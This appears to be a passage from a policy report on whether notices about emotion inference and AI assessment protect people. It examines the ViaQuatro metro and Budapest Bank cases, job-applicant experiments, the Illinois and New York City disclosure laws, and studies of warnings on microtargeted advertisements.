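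The judgment bars ViaQuatro from collecting passengers' images or other personal data without prior consent. Before resuming, the company must give passengers clear and specific information. The judge awarded R$100,000 in damages, reasoning that R$100 million was excessive and might harm the service or raise fares. An appeal court increased the sum to R$500,000 on 10 May 2023, according to Idec (2023), and the company could still appeal. Idec's lawyer described the doors as "forced market research".

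### Budapest Bank's ranking of angry callers

Budapest Bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed the caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff used the ranking to decide whom to call back. This description comes from *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Hungarian data protection authority's summary of the case, which the European Data Protection Board republished.

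The bank hoped to prevent complaints, keep customers and make its nearly 180 call-centre employees more efficient. The software analysed the speed, volume and pitch of people's speech and the length of their pauses. Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* (2022), by the Budapest office of the law firm CMS, reports that the developer kept the details secret and that the bank did not know which characteristics determined the ranking. The bank therefore could not have fully explained a customer's position on the list.

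The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention, which was accurate, but it did not mention emotions. *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (Lewis Silkin, 2022) reports that the bank admitted it had not told callers about the analysis and said that doing so would have made the introductions to calls too long. This objection would have some merit if the bank had to read out the full privacy notice, which the CMS lawyers estimate would add 10 to 15 minutes to a call. But they recommend a brief message that refers callers to the full text, and it takes only a few seconds to say that software will estimate the caller's emotions.

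Callers could not have avoided the analysis either. The authority found that the system had no technical way to handle an objection, and that the bank knew this when it planned and ran the system. It also held that giving up telephone service was not a real option for customers.

In its decision of 8 February 2022, the authority found that the bank had no valid legal basis for the analysis and had denied customers information and the right to object. The bank's own assessment had classed the analysis as high-risk, but the bank had not put its safeguards into practice. The bank argued that the system let it manage with fewer staff, and the authority replied that this alone did not justify overriding people's rights.

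Unlike the judge in São Paulo, the authority also considered whether the technology worked. It called the system's effectiveness "highly questionable" because the software recognised no emotion in 91.96% of cases. That figure is weak evidence that the software failed, because most people who ring a bank may be fairly calm, and software that finds emotion in 8% of calls could be right. A better test would count how many callers were angry and how many of those the software missed. The CMS lawyers suggest that finding even a tenth of the angry or desperate customers could be useful.

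The authority fined the bank HUF 250 million, or about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue the rest of its analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. The order also covered employees, whose voices the bank had analysed to measure their performance. Lewis Silkin says the bank had to limit that analysis to what was necessary and inform employees properly. The AI Act's workplace ban would now prohibit any part of the analysis that inferred employees' emotions.

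It is unclear what the bank changed afterwards, or whether the fine was upheld in full. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025) notes that companies have appealed against the country's highest fines "quite successfully", but gives no outcome for this one.

### What a notice would have changed for a commuter or a caller

If ViaQuatro had operated under Article 50(3) and put a clear sign at the entrance to every platform, a passenger who objected could have taken a bus. If the bus took 15 minutes longer each way, avoiding the cameras would have added about 110 hours of travel over 220 working days. Few people would accept that to keep an advertiser from guessing their mood.

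Looking away from the screens would have been easier. The cameras estimated the reactions of people who looked at the advertisements, so a passenger who turned away might have avoided the emotion estimate, though perhaps not the head count. A sign would therefore have been of some use to adults who noticed it, but of little use to a child drawn to a bright screen.

Two public bodies that took part in the case emphasised different wrongs. The Public Defenders' Office complained that passengers lacked the minimum information they needed to protest, and a sign would have addressed much of that complaint. The Public Prosecutor's Office thought the gravest abuse was that people had to take part in market research to use public transport, which a sign would not have changed.

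The court's requirement of prior consent deals with compulsion, but it is hard to meet on a station platform, because a camera has to film a person's face before it can tell whether they have agreed. ViaQuatro could perhaps have set up a marked area for willing passengers, but it could not have measured everyone who walked past. Requiring everyone's prior consent in an open public place therefore works much like a ban. It also protects people who never notice a sign, because the company may not measure them unless they opt in.

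A notice could have changed how the bank's callers behaved without protecting them. An angry customer who knew about the software might have tried to sound calm and dropped down the callback list, while another might have shouted to move up it. The software would still have analysed both. Protection is also hard to define here, because a high anger score could bring a customer some help. A caller who opted out would have gained privacy but might have lost the callback.

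Budapest Bank could easily have let customers refuse the analysis and still use the telephone service. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* explains that people must know about the analysis and be able to object before it happens, since an objection afterwards is worthless. The bank's software ran at night, so an employee could have noted an objection during the call and excluded the recording several hours before the analysis began. This would have mattered most to people who could not easily visit a branch or use a website, because they would have lost the most by hanging up.

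Article 50(3) would not have required such an option, and a notice alone would not have made the bank's system lawful. The law firms differ in emphasis on what more the bank needed, but their accounts are compatible because the authority objected most strongly to the emotion analysis. CMS stresses that the authority did not treat AI analysis of calls as unlawful in itself, though the authority hinted that only informed and freely given consent would be enough. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports that the authority considered emotion analysis justifiable only in rare situations, such as some patient treatment.

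### Whether a duty to disclose would have deterred the operators

Both operators already had a legal duty to inform people, ViaQuatro under the Brazilian consumer code and Budapest Bank under the GDPR, but they deployed their systems without proper notice anyway. This is only weak evidence about disclosure duties in general, because court records leave out companies that considered emotion analysis and dropped it because they would have had to tell customers.

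Article 50(3) might have worked somewhat better because it refers specifically to emotion recognition, so the bank could not have satisfied it with a phrase like "quality assurance". But the bank's stated reason for not mentioning the analysis was the length of the introduction, not a fear that customers would object. If that was the real reason, the bank would probably have added one sentence and continued the analysis. If it was actually embarrassed, it might have given up the analysis, provided it expected the authority to enforce the duty.

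The fine was small. Lewis Silkin says the investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, or about 40 months, so the fine comes to about €90 per month for each of the 180 call-centre employees. If the software saved the bank more than that, the bank may have made money despite the fine, leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity. When it adopted the system, it could also expect a fair chance that nobody would find out. The AI Act would not necessarily deter companies more, because its maximum fine for a missing notice is lower than the GDPR's, and the bank's fine was only about 3% of the €20 million the GDPR already allowed.

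Access Now estimates that the São Paulo ruling would protect about 350,000 passers-by. The original damages come to less than a third of a real per person, and the increased damages to about R$1.43. The interim order put much more pressure on ViaQuatro, because disobeying it for two days would have cost as much as the original award.

Hungarian companies may now have more reason to worry about enforcement. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), the authority has reviewed how banks use AI, and its inspections rose by 52% in 2025. However, the Budapest Bank fine is still the country's highest under the GDPR, and the authority's data protection fines in 2025 totalled HUF 67 million, about a quarter of that fine.

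A notice could also deter companies by making them easier to catch. Idec sued within about four months after the doors appeared. The bank's software was much harder for outsiders to discover. The authority learned of it only through a separate procedure and opened its investigation in 2021. A recorded message could have alerted the authority as soon as the analysis started.

A dispute about British railway stations shows how little outsiders can establish without proper notice. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) that some stations had analysed passengers' emotions. Documents the group obtained suggested using a "customer emotion metric" to measure satisfaction, according to Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech*. Network Rail, which runs the rail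 infrastructure, denied that any emotion analysis took place, according to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*. Network Rail confirmed that software had estimated passengers' age and gender, but said it had ended that part of the trial.

In the EU, the age and gender estimates would now be enough to require a notice under Article 50(3). A notice that named each kind of analysis would have put Network Rail's position on record from the start, and campaigners could have compared it with the documents. But a company willing to hide the analysis can also omit the notice, and a regulator then has to discover both the analysis and the missing notice.

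## Job applicants who are told that AI will assess them

Metro passengers in São Paulo and callers to Budapest Bank never got a proper notice about emotion inference. Researchers have tested something close to such a notice with job applicants, mostly in online experiments. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies compared people who expected an AI to assess them with people who expected a human to do it. Those who expected an AI emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, which the researchers call the "AI assessment effect".

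No participant in these studies was told that software would measure their emotions, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the effect of disclosing emotion inference. But they show that a sentence telling people who or what will assess them can change how they behave, and that the direction of the change depends on what they think the software is looking for.

### How people describe themselves to an AI

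In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half read that a person would. The researchers gave no details of the task, because details might have suggested that one approach would work better. Participants rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me" on a scale from 1 to 7.

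People who expected an AI averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements, against 5.59 for those who expected a human. On the intuitive statements they averaged 4.20, against 4.82. The analytical averages were 0.44 standard deviations apart (d = 0.44). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one expecting an AI would have the higher analytical score roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

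Goergen and colleagues think the cause is a belief that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor does. Participants rated the AI's emphasis on analysis at 5.79 and the human's at 4.19. Expecting an AI raised the belief by about 1.61 points, and each extra point of belief went with a rise of 0.18 in the analytical score. The product of the two, 0.29, is about 70% of the total difference of 0.41. This calculation cannot prove that the belief was the cause, because analytical people may also be more inclined to think that AI gives weight to analysis.

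Four similar studies found effects between d = 0.22 and d = 0.72. Study 2 found d = 0.30 in a sample of 1,166 Americans matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The effect did not differ detectably with how much people knew about AI, how much they liked it or how often they used it. It was stronger in younger people and was not detectable above the age of about 62. It also seemed stronger among unemployed people than employed people, but the evidence for this was weak.

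People also polish their self-descriptions for human assessors, so Study 3 included a group who described themselves with no mention of an assessment. Among the 1,138 people who completed both stages, this group averaged 5.42 on the analytical statements, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Expecting an AI therefore shifted people's self-descriptions more than twice as far from the first group's average as expecting a human did.

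At least four days later, the researchers assigned everyone to an AI or a human assessor again, so some participants described themselves to both. The researchers used these participants' answers in an exploratory calculation of who would get a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed under an AI assessor but failed under a human one. Other thresholds gave similar patterns. However, it would not be sensible for an employer to hire on one self-rated score. The 27% is also not adjusted for people who would cross the threshold just because they answered the same questions differently on another day.

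In Study 4, the researchers truthfully told 1,789 people that their performance on a ranking task would decide whether they joined a paid-work pool for research participants. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least descriptive of themselves. Their score was the sum of the ranks they gave the analytical attributes, from 10 if these took the top four places to 26 if they took the bottom four, so a lower score meant a more analytical self-description. The median was 18 for people who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The effect was small (r = 0.11), with the assessor accounting for only about 1% of the variation in rankings.

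### What people think the software is looking for

Goergen and colleagues used the same ranking task to test whether beliefs about the software caused the effect. In Study 5a, one group had to write why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In Study 5b, the researchers told one group that it was a "misjudgment" to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and asked them to write a reason why it might focus on those as well. In Study 6, one group read that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision, which is what some employers tell applicants.

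The table gives the median scores. A lower score means a more analytical self-description.

| Study | Expected a human | Expected an algorithm or AI | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 16 | None |
| 5a | 20 | 18 | 20, after questioning their own expectations |
| 5b | 20 | 19 | 21, after considering that the algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 19, with an AI first and a human making the final decision |

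Study 5b is the most relevant to emotion inference. Two of its three groups knew that an algorithm would assess them. Compared with the group facing a human, one of these described themselves as more analytical and the other as less analytical. Knowing that an algorithm would assess them therefore cannot alone explain how people behaved. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the algorithm would reward, and a few sentences were enough to reverse the effect.

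A notice of emotion inference would tell people that the software takes emotion into account, so Study 5b is the best available guide to its effect. It suggests that applicants might present themselves as warmer or more intuitive, whereas a notice that mentioned only "AI" would have the opposite effect. But ranking words on a list is different from controlling one's face and voice. An applicant who learns that software is scoring their expressions might smile more, or might show as little expression as possible.

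There are several reasons to be careful with Study 5b. The reversal was tiny (r = 0.06 compared with the human group). The instructions also went well beyond an ordinary notice, because participants had to argue for the idea in writing, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. In a pretest, the same instructions reduced the belief that AI favours analysis only to the level people held about a human assessor. This would explain why the result returned to the human result of 20, but not why it went past it. Goergen and colleagues attributed the overshoot to how explicit the instructions were.

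Uneven dropout is another problem. About 16% of the group that had to write about emotion and intuition (144 people) left before finishing, compared with about 4% each of those who expected an algorithm (31) and those who expected a person (34). Most left at the writing task. If people who dislike writing also tend to be more analytical, for example, their leaving would have made the remaining group look more intuitive. Study 5a had the same problem, with 196 dropouts in its writing group. The wording also mattered in Study 6, which had no writing task and similar dropout across groups. Mentioning a human decision-maker there removed about half of the difference in medians.

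Applicants who get a short notice have to guess which behaviour the software scores highly, and they may guess wrong. A fuller notice would correct those guesses, but it would also let applicants put on the behaviour that scores well. An employer might see that as a reason to disclose less. However, some applicants will hear about the system from a coach or a friend anyway, and a full notice would at least give everyone the same information.

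### From experiments to real applicants

A law requiring employers to tell applicants about AI assessment would probably change behaviour less than these experiments suggest. Employers that start giving notice are usually already using the software, so the law changes only whether applicants are told about it. Many applicants who are not told already suspect that software is involved. Goergen and colleagues mostly compared assessment by an AI with assessment by a human, which is a sharper contrast.

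The researchers surveyed 1,421 people who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, a recruitment software company that had not told them whether a human or an algorithm would assess them. Asked who they thought had assessed them, on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), they gave an average answer of 4.69. People who suspected more algorithmic involvement also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12. A notice that an algorithm is judging them may change little for applicants who already assume it.

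The only field experiment was a pilot on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The researchers advertised two event-planning jobs that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. On a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), the 148 applicants to the AI-assessed job averaged 4.41 and the 130 applicants to the other job averaged 4.02. The researchers alternated batches of invitations between the two jobs and could not guarantee random assignment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the difference in scores. The pilot was also the only study in which people could avoid an AI assessor by not applying for a real job. There is no sign in the application numbers that they did, although the researchers had not designed the pilot to measure avoidance.

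Almost all the other participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. No job they needed was at stake, and most only read a few paragraphs and filled in a form. Real applicants have more reason to adjust their behaviour, but they are also busier and may skip the notice.

Like the survey the University of Michigan described, research on emotion inference at work has mostly recorded attitudes rather than reactions to a notice. *My Boss the Computer* (2021), an analysis of how future job seekers in different cultures view emotional AI in recruitment and monitoring, called the technology's impact on individuals at work "understudied". Five years later, there is still little evidence of what applicants do after reading that software will score their enthusiasm. The closest may be Suen and Hung's work on video interviews, which is cited by Goergen and colleagues.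 Candidates' faking could increase or decrease depending on the AI's interface and whether a human interviewer took part.

### Whether the adjustment protects anyone

The same software still uses the same data to assess an applicant who adjusts their behaviour. The studies therefore show that behaviour changes, but whether the change protects the applicant depends on what happens next.

If the software does reward analytical answers, an applicant who gives more of them may get a job they would otherwise have missed. But when only one job is open, another applicant then misses out. If everyone raises their score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and nobody benefits. If only some applicants adjust their answers, the job may go to whoever best guesses what the software rewards. Research that Goergen and colleagues cite links this sort of strategic self-presentation to worse performance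 in the job afterwards, so an applicant could win a job that suits them badly.

The adjustment may also hurt applicants, because their belief about what the AI values can be false. A system that infers emotion might give a low score to someone who has suppressed all feeling to look logical. In Study 4, participants emphasised their analytical side under an algorithm whether or not they thought the position called for analytical ability, which hints that people do not check whether their guess about the AI fits the job. In exploratory results from Study 3, people expecting an AI also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, ethical and social considerations, and effort, though few employers would favour an applicant for reporting less effort.

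Even a successful adjustment can be tiring, like the enforced cheerfulness that Roemmich and colleagues described at work. Applicants who know that a camera is judging their mood have to manage their face and voice while answering questions. Goergen and colleagues did not measure this strain, but they suggest that future research examine the long-term effects on psychological well-being. A full evaluation of a disclosure notice in hiring would need to cover this strain, who got the job, and whether the software judged applicants correctly.

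Applicants would have more direct protection if they could refuse the assessment and still have a fair chance of the job, but none of the experiments offered this. In the six steps from notice to protection, the researchers tested what happens when people notice and understand a message, but not when they also have an acceptable alternative. People could do little else, so it is not surprising that they changed their answers.

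### The notice laws in Illinois and New York City

The EU bans most emotion recognition in recruitment. Illinois and New York City rely much more on telling applicants.

One of Illinois's two relevant laws, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2020, requires employers to tell applicants when AI is used in a video interview, explain how it works and obtain their consent beforehand, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*. This comes closer to protecting applicants than notice alone, because a system that reads faces or voices during an interview would need their agreement. But the consent requirement offers little protection to applicants who think refusing will end their application.

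The newer law, Public Act 103-804, took effect in January 2026 and covers more than interviews. Employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Gage, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, quote its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives" how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition, this definition does not depend on biometric data, so it seems to cover software that infers an applicant's mood from a written answer, as long as the employer uses the result in one of these decisions.

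The required content of the Illinois notice is unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the state's Department of Human Rights proposed that employers should explain how they use the technology and what kinds of data it considers. Within weeks, the department temporarily withdrew the proposal and cancelled a public hearing planned for 10 June. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the duty to give notice remained in force. Employers therefore had to give notice without knowing what it should say, and Study 5b suggests that the content could matter as much as whether notice is given.

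New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it uses such a tool, and which job qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the rules. If software scored candidates for enthusiasm, the notice should therefore mention enthusiasm. The EU's notice of emotion recognition does not have to include this detail, and Study 5b suggests that the detail makes a notice more likely to change how candidates present themselves.

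Employers must give candidates the notice at least ten business days before using the tool, which gives candidates time to prepare or ask for an adjustment. However, an employer can meet this requirement by posting a general notice that need not mention any particular job in the employment section of its website. Someone who applies through another website may never see it.

Sources disagree about whether candidates can refuse AI assessment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to opt out by requesting an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation. New York City's own guidance says only that the notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that employers need not offer a human alternative unless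 another law requires one, which would mean that most candidates who object can only withdraw.

The law also requires an independent "bias audit" every year, and employers must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city does not require employers to act on it. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not disability or age. They also do not test whether software meant to detect enthusiasm does so.

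### How many employers posted a notice

Few employers seem to have posted audit reports or notices. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a determined applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both.

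These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed notices after people applied, which the students could not see because they did not apply. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the same tool can be covered at one company but not at another, depending on how much weight each says it gives to the score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer owed one. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

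The reason makes little difference to applicants. Students who failed to find a notice had clicked through an average of 17 pages, and they often struggled to tell the relevant documents from privacy policies and diversity statements. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tools used. In the six-step chain, most notices failed at delivery or attention, before an applicant could decide whether to smile more or sound more logical.

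The law did change some firms' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City, though it continued elsewhere. This protected its New York applicants without their having to read anything. But 23 of the 26 firms that replied said the law did not apply to them. The researchers also found that one employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a published one could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

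Later searches found more audits, but not many. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the enforcement agency, told the city council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, was not expert in AI, and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Applicants who never see a notice are unlikely to complain that one is missing, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied.

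The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found another reason for the low number. When auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency, DLA Piper reports. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", and the agency agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

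Employers may now take the law more seriously. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But most of the recent agency initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service.

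The city has also ordered a study that could produce some of the missing evidence on how people respond. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires officials to examine how algorithmic tools affect hiring and daily work, and to include any feedback from employees. The law covers only the city's own workforce and sets no deadline for the study. It also does not require officials to compare people who received a notice with people who did not, which is needed to tell whether the notice made any difference.

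## Warnings that an advertisement is tailored to the reader's psychology

Job applicants who know that software will assess them can change their answers. Readers can do less, because the company has already used its estimate of them to tailor the advertisement. A warning can still help if it makes them harder to persuade.

Psychological microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to suit one person's psychological characteristics. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political advertisements that suited their personality and put a pop-up warning over some of them. The warning closely resembles a notice of emotion-based advertising because it appeared with the advertisement and referred to the reader's own psychology.

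The characteristic was openness to experience, a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out new experiences and self-examination. Openness is fairly stable, whereas a mood may pass within the hour, so a warning about a mood-matched advertisement would reach people while they were still anxious or sad and perhaps less able to use it. People may also mind mood targeting more. The social media users whom Andalibi and Buss interviewed regarded emotions as intimate, and learning that a company thinks you feel worthless is worse than learning that it thinks you like new things. The pop-up experiments are therefore better evidence of how a warning about mood targeting would work than of how large its effect would be.

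### The pop-up experiments

The experiments built on *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), which found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. The effect was small. In a simulation, matching the text to the reader's personality persuaded 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than a typical mismatch did.

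For the warning studies, Carrella and colleagues recruited people whose questionnaire answers put them in the top or bottom 30% for openness. They took real advertisements from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK, and used a language model to score how much each text would appeal to open people. Each participant saw 15 advertisements in random order, without pictures or the advertiser's name. Five did not suit the participant's personality, five did, and five suited it and came with a pop-up warning that stayed on the screen until the participant closed it. "Targeted" here means that the researchers matched the advertisements to the participant's personality, not that the original campaigns had aimed them at that person.

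In the final version of the pop-up, participants read that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was "likely a result of psychological microtargeting". In Study 1, the pop-up also explained microtargeting and its dangers. For Study 2a, the researchers moved the explanation to the instructions and added a comprehension question. They also dropped government advice, such as Covid-19 measures, because a warning might have made good advice look manipulative. Study 2b repeated Study 2a with people who had never taken part in this research.

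Participants rated each advertisement from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". The table shows how much higher they rated the targeted advertisements than the untargeted ones, and how much the pop-up lowered the ratings.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeting | Fall with the pop-up (95% interval) | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
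| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 (−0.044 to 0.097) | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 (−0.039 to 0.106) | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 (0.001 to 0.126) | 37% |

Only the fall in Study 2b was statistically significant, and only narrowly. Carrella and colleagues concluded that the warning had no meaningful effect in any of the studies.

### Whether the warning really did nothing

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, so Carrella and colleagues also ran equivalence tests. Researchers first choose a range of effects around zero that they consider too small to matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that range, they treat the effect as practically zero. The range here was plus or minus 0.126 points, and all three intervals fell inside it.

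However, the band of effects counted as zero was very wide compared with the advantage of targeting, which was only 0.149 to 0.215 points. The band covered between 59% and 85% of that advantage, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still counted as having no effect. The band was a software default, a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings, and the researchers had not preregistered the tests.

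A better test would compare the warning's effect with the advantage it was meant to remove. If removing a quarter of that advantage is enough to matter, the band would be about 0.04 to 0.05 points, depending on the study, and none of the three intervals would fit inside it. The power calculation has the same weakness. Carrella and colleagues calculated that each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in persuasiveness, but 5% of an average rating of about 2.7 is 0.14 points, which is again most of the advantage.

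Pooling the studies, weighted by precision, gives a rough estimate that the warning reduced the advantage of tailored advertisements by about 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from nearly zero to 0.08. The average advantage was about 0.18 points, so the warning probably removed about a quarter of it, though anything from almost none to nearly half is plausible. This calculation ignores uncertainty in the size of the advantage and any overlap in participants and advertisements between the studies. The result supports the paper's title, since the warning plainly failed to eliminate the advantage, but it does not support the stronger claim that the warning made no practical difference.

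The design may also have hidden part of the effect. In Studies 2a and 2b, everyone read about microtargeting before they saw any advertisements, and knew that the pop-up would appear on only some of the targeted ones. Participants may have been on their guard throughout, which would shrink the difference between advertisements with and without the pop-up. But some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and given lower ratings to the advertisements with the pop-up. A pilot with 565 people avoided part of this problem by showing the pop-up to only one group, but it had just a 25% chance of detecting the effect the researchers sought.

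It is also unclear how changes in these ratings relate to behaviour. Simchon and colleagues defend self-rated persuasiveness by citing a meta-analysis in which it correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation, and intentions may differ from how people vote. A reader might call an advertisement persuasive and discount it anyway. Carrella and colleagues suggest that a pop-up could reduce clicking and sharing without changing the ratings.

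Even a small effect could matter in a campaign that reaches millions. If a warning removed a quarter of the advantage in the simulation by Simchon and colleagues, about 600 fewer people in every 100,000 would be persuaded. Nearly 1,900 still would be, even if everyone read the warning. Participants had to close each pop-up by hand and saw only five, whereas people who see the same warning every day tend to stop noticing it.

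### Telling people where the information came from

Other researchers have found that disclosure can make an advertisement less effective, depending on what it reveals. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, first asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways of targeting advertisements on Facebook. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.08 for using what people had stated about themselves and 3.11 for using what the company had inferred. People also found tracking on other websites less acceptable than tracking on the site that showed the advertisement. Kim and colleagues compare this to friendship, where you may tell a friend that you are trying to lose weight but resent the friend for guessing.

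In two experiments, researchers tested how people respond when an advertiser discloses how it used their data to target them. In the first, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an advertisement for an online art gallery. For some, a message next to the advertisement said it was based on information they had "stated" or information that "we inferred about you". Interest in visiting the gallery's website and buying from it averaged 2.52 out of 7 with the "inferred" message, 3.10 with the "stated" message and 2.96 with no message. In a similar experiment with 449 people and a fictitious bookshop, interest averaged 2.83 when the message revealed tracking on another website, 3.56 when it revealed tracking on the same site and 3.87 with no message.

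The Intercept reported these results as falls of 24% for tracking and 17% for inference. These percentages are changes in average ratings, not the number of people who lost interest, and each compares one unwelcome message with the other two groups combined. The "inferred" message had a modest effect, about 0.3 standard deviations compared with no message.

These results fit those of Carrella and colleagues, whose participants knew that the researchers had measured their openness from their survey answers. That makes the pop-up more like the "stated" message, which did not reduce interest either. Carrella and colleagues also raise this possibility, and add that some participants may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* similarly describes how people can feel either validated or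 intruded upon by the same sign that a company knows them.

A warning may therefore work mainly when it makes people worry about their privacy. In *Triggering the Personalization Backfire Effect*, highly personalised advertisements did no better than generic ones once researchers had raised participants' privacy concerns. A notice that a company has inferred someone's emotions would probably raise more concern than one about a personality questionnaire, so the pop-up experiments may understate the effect of emotion notices.

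But everyone in the art gallery experiment saw the same advertisement, whatever their profile, so Kim and colleagues measured how much the message put people off, not whether it cancelled the advantage of a well-matched advertisement. They also placed the message where people could hardly miss it, whereas Facebook users had to click a button to find the explanation.

Disclosure can also help the advertiser. Kim and colleagues ran two field experiments on websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. In the first, with 9,079 users, changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate on the recommended products from about 9% to 10%, and people spent more on them. In the second, with 1,862 users, a heading that referred to "what you've shared with us" raised the click rate from about 8% to 12%, with no detectable change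 in spending. The researchers attribute these results to members' trust in the sites, but they did not vary trust, so other explanations are possible. The review *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025) similarly concludes that an icon disclosing targeting can give people a reason to trust the advertiser.

These field experiments measured actual behaviour, but they tested only disclosures that people find acceptable. Neither website told its members that it had inferred something about them. The danger with emotion inference is that a company will word its notice to sound like the acceptable kind. People would then know slightly more and buy more, so the notice would change their behaviour without protecting them.

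### Learning to recognise a targeted advertisement

A person who can tell that an advertisement is aimed at their personality might not need a warning. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested this ability in 284 British women aged 18 to 40. The women judged whether each of ten beauty advertisements was aimed at someone with their personality. Half the advertisements were designed for extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and half for introverts. One group first took an eight-question test of extraversion and saw how they compared with other people. They judged 90% of the advertisements correctly, compared with 64% in a group that first answered questions about technology instead, where guessing would have given 50%.

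A second experiment, with 544 people, tested the parts of this training separately. People who completed the extraversion test without seeing their result were 83% accurate, compared with 72% for those who read a description of extraversion and 70% for those who read about something unrelated. The benefit came from thinking about themselves rather than from learning which trait the advertiser used.

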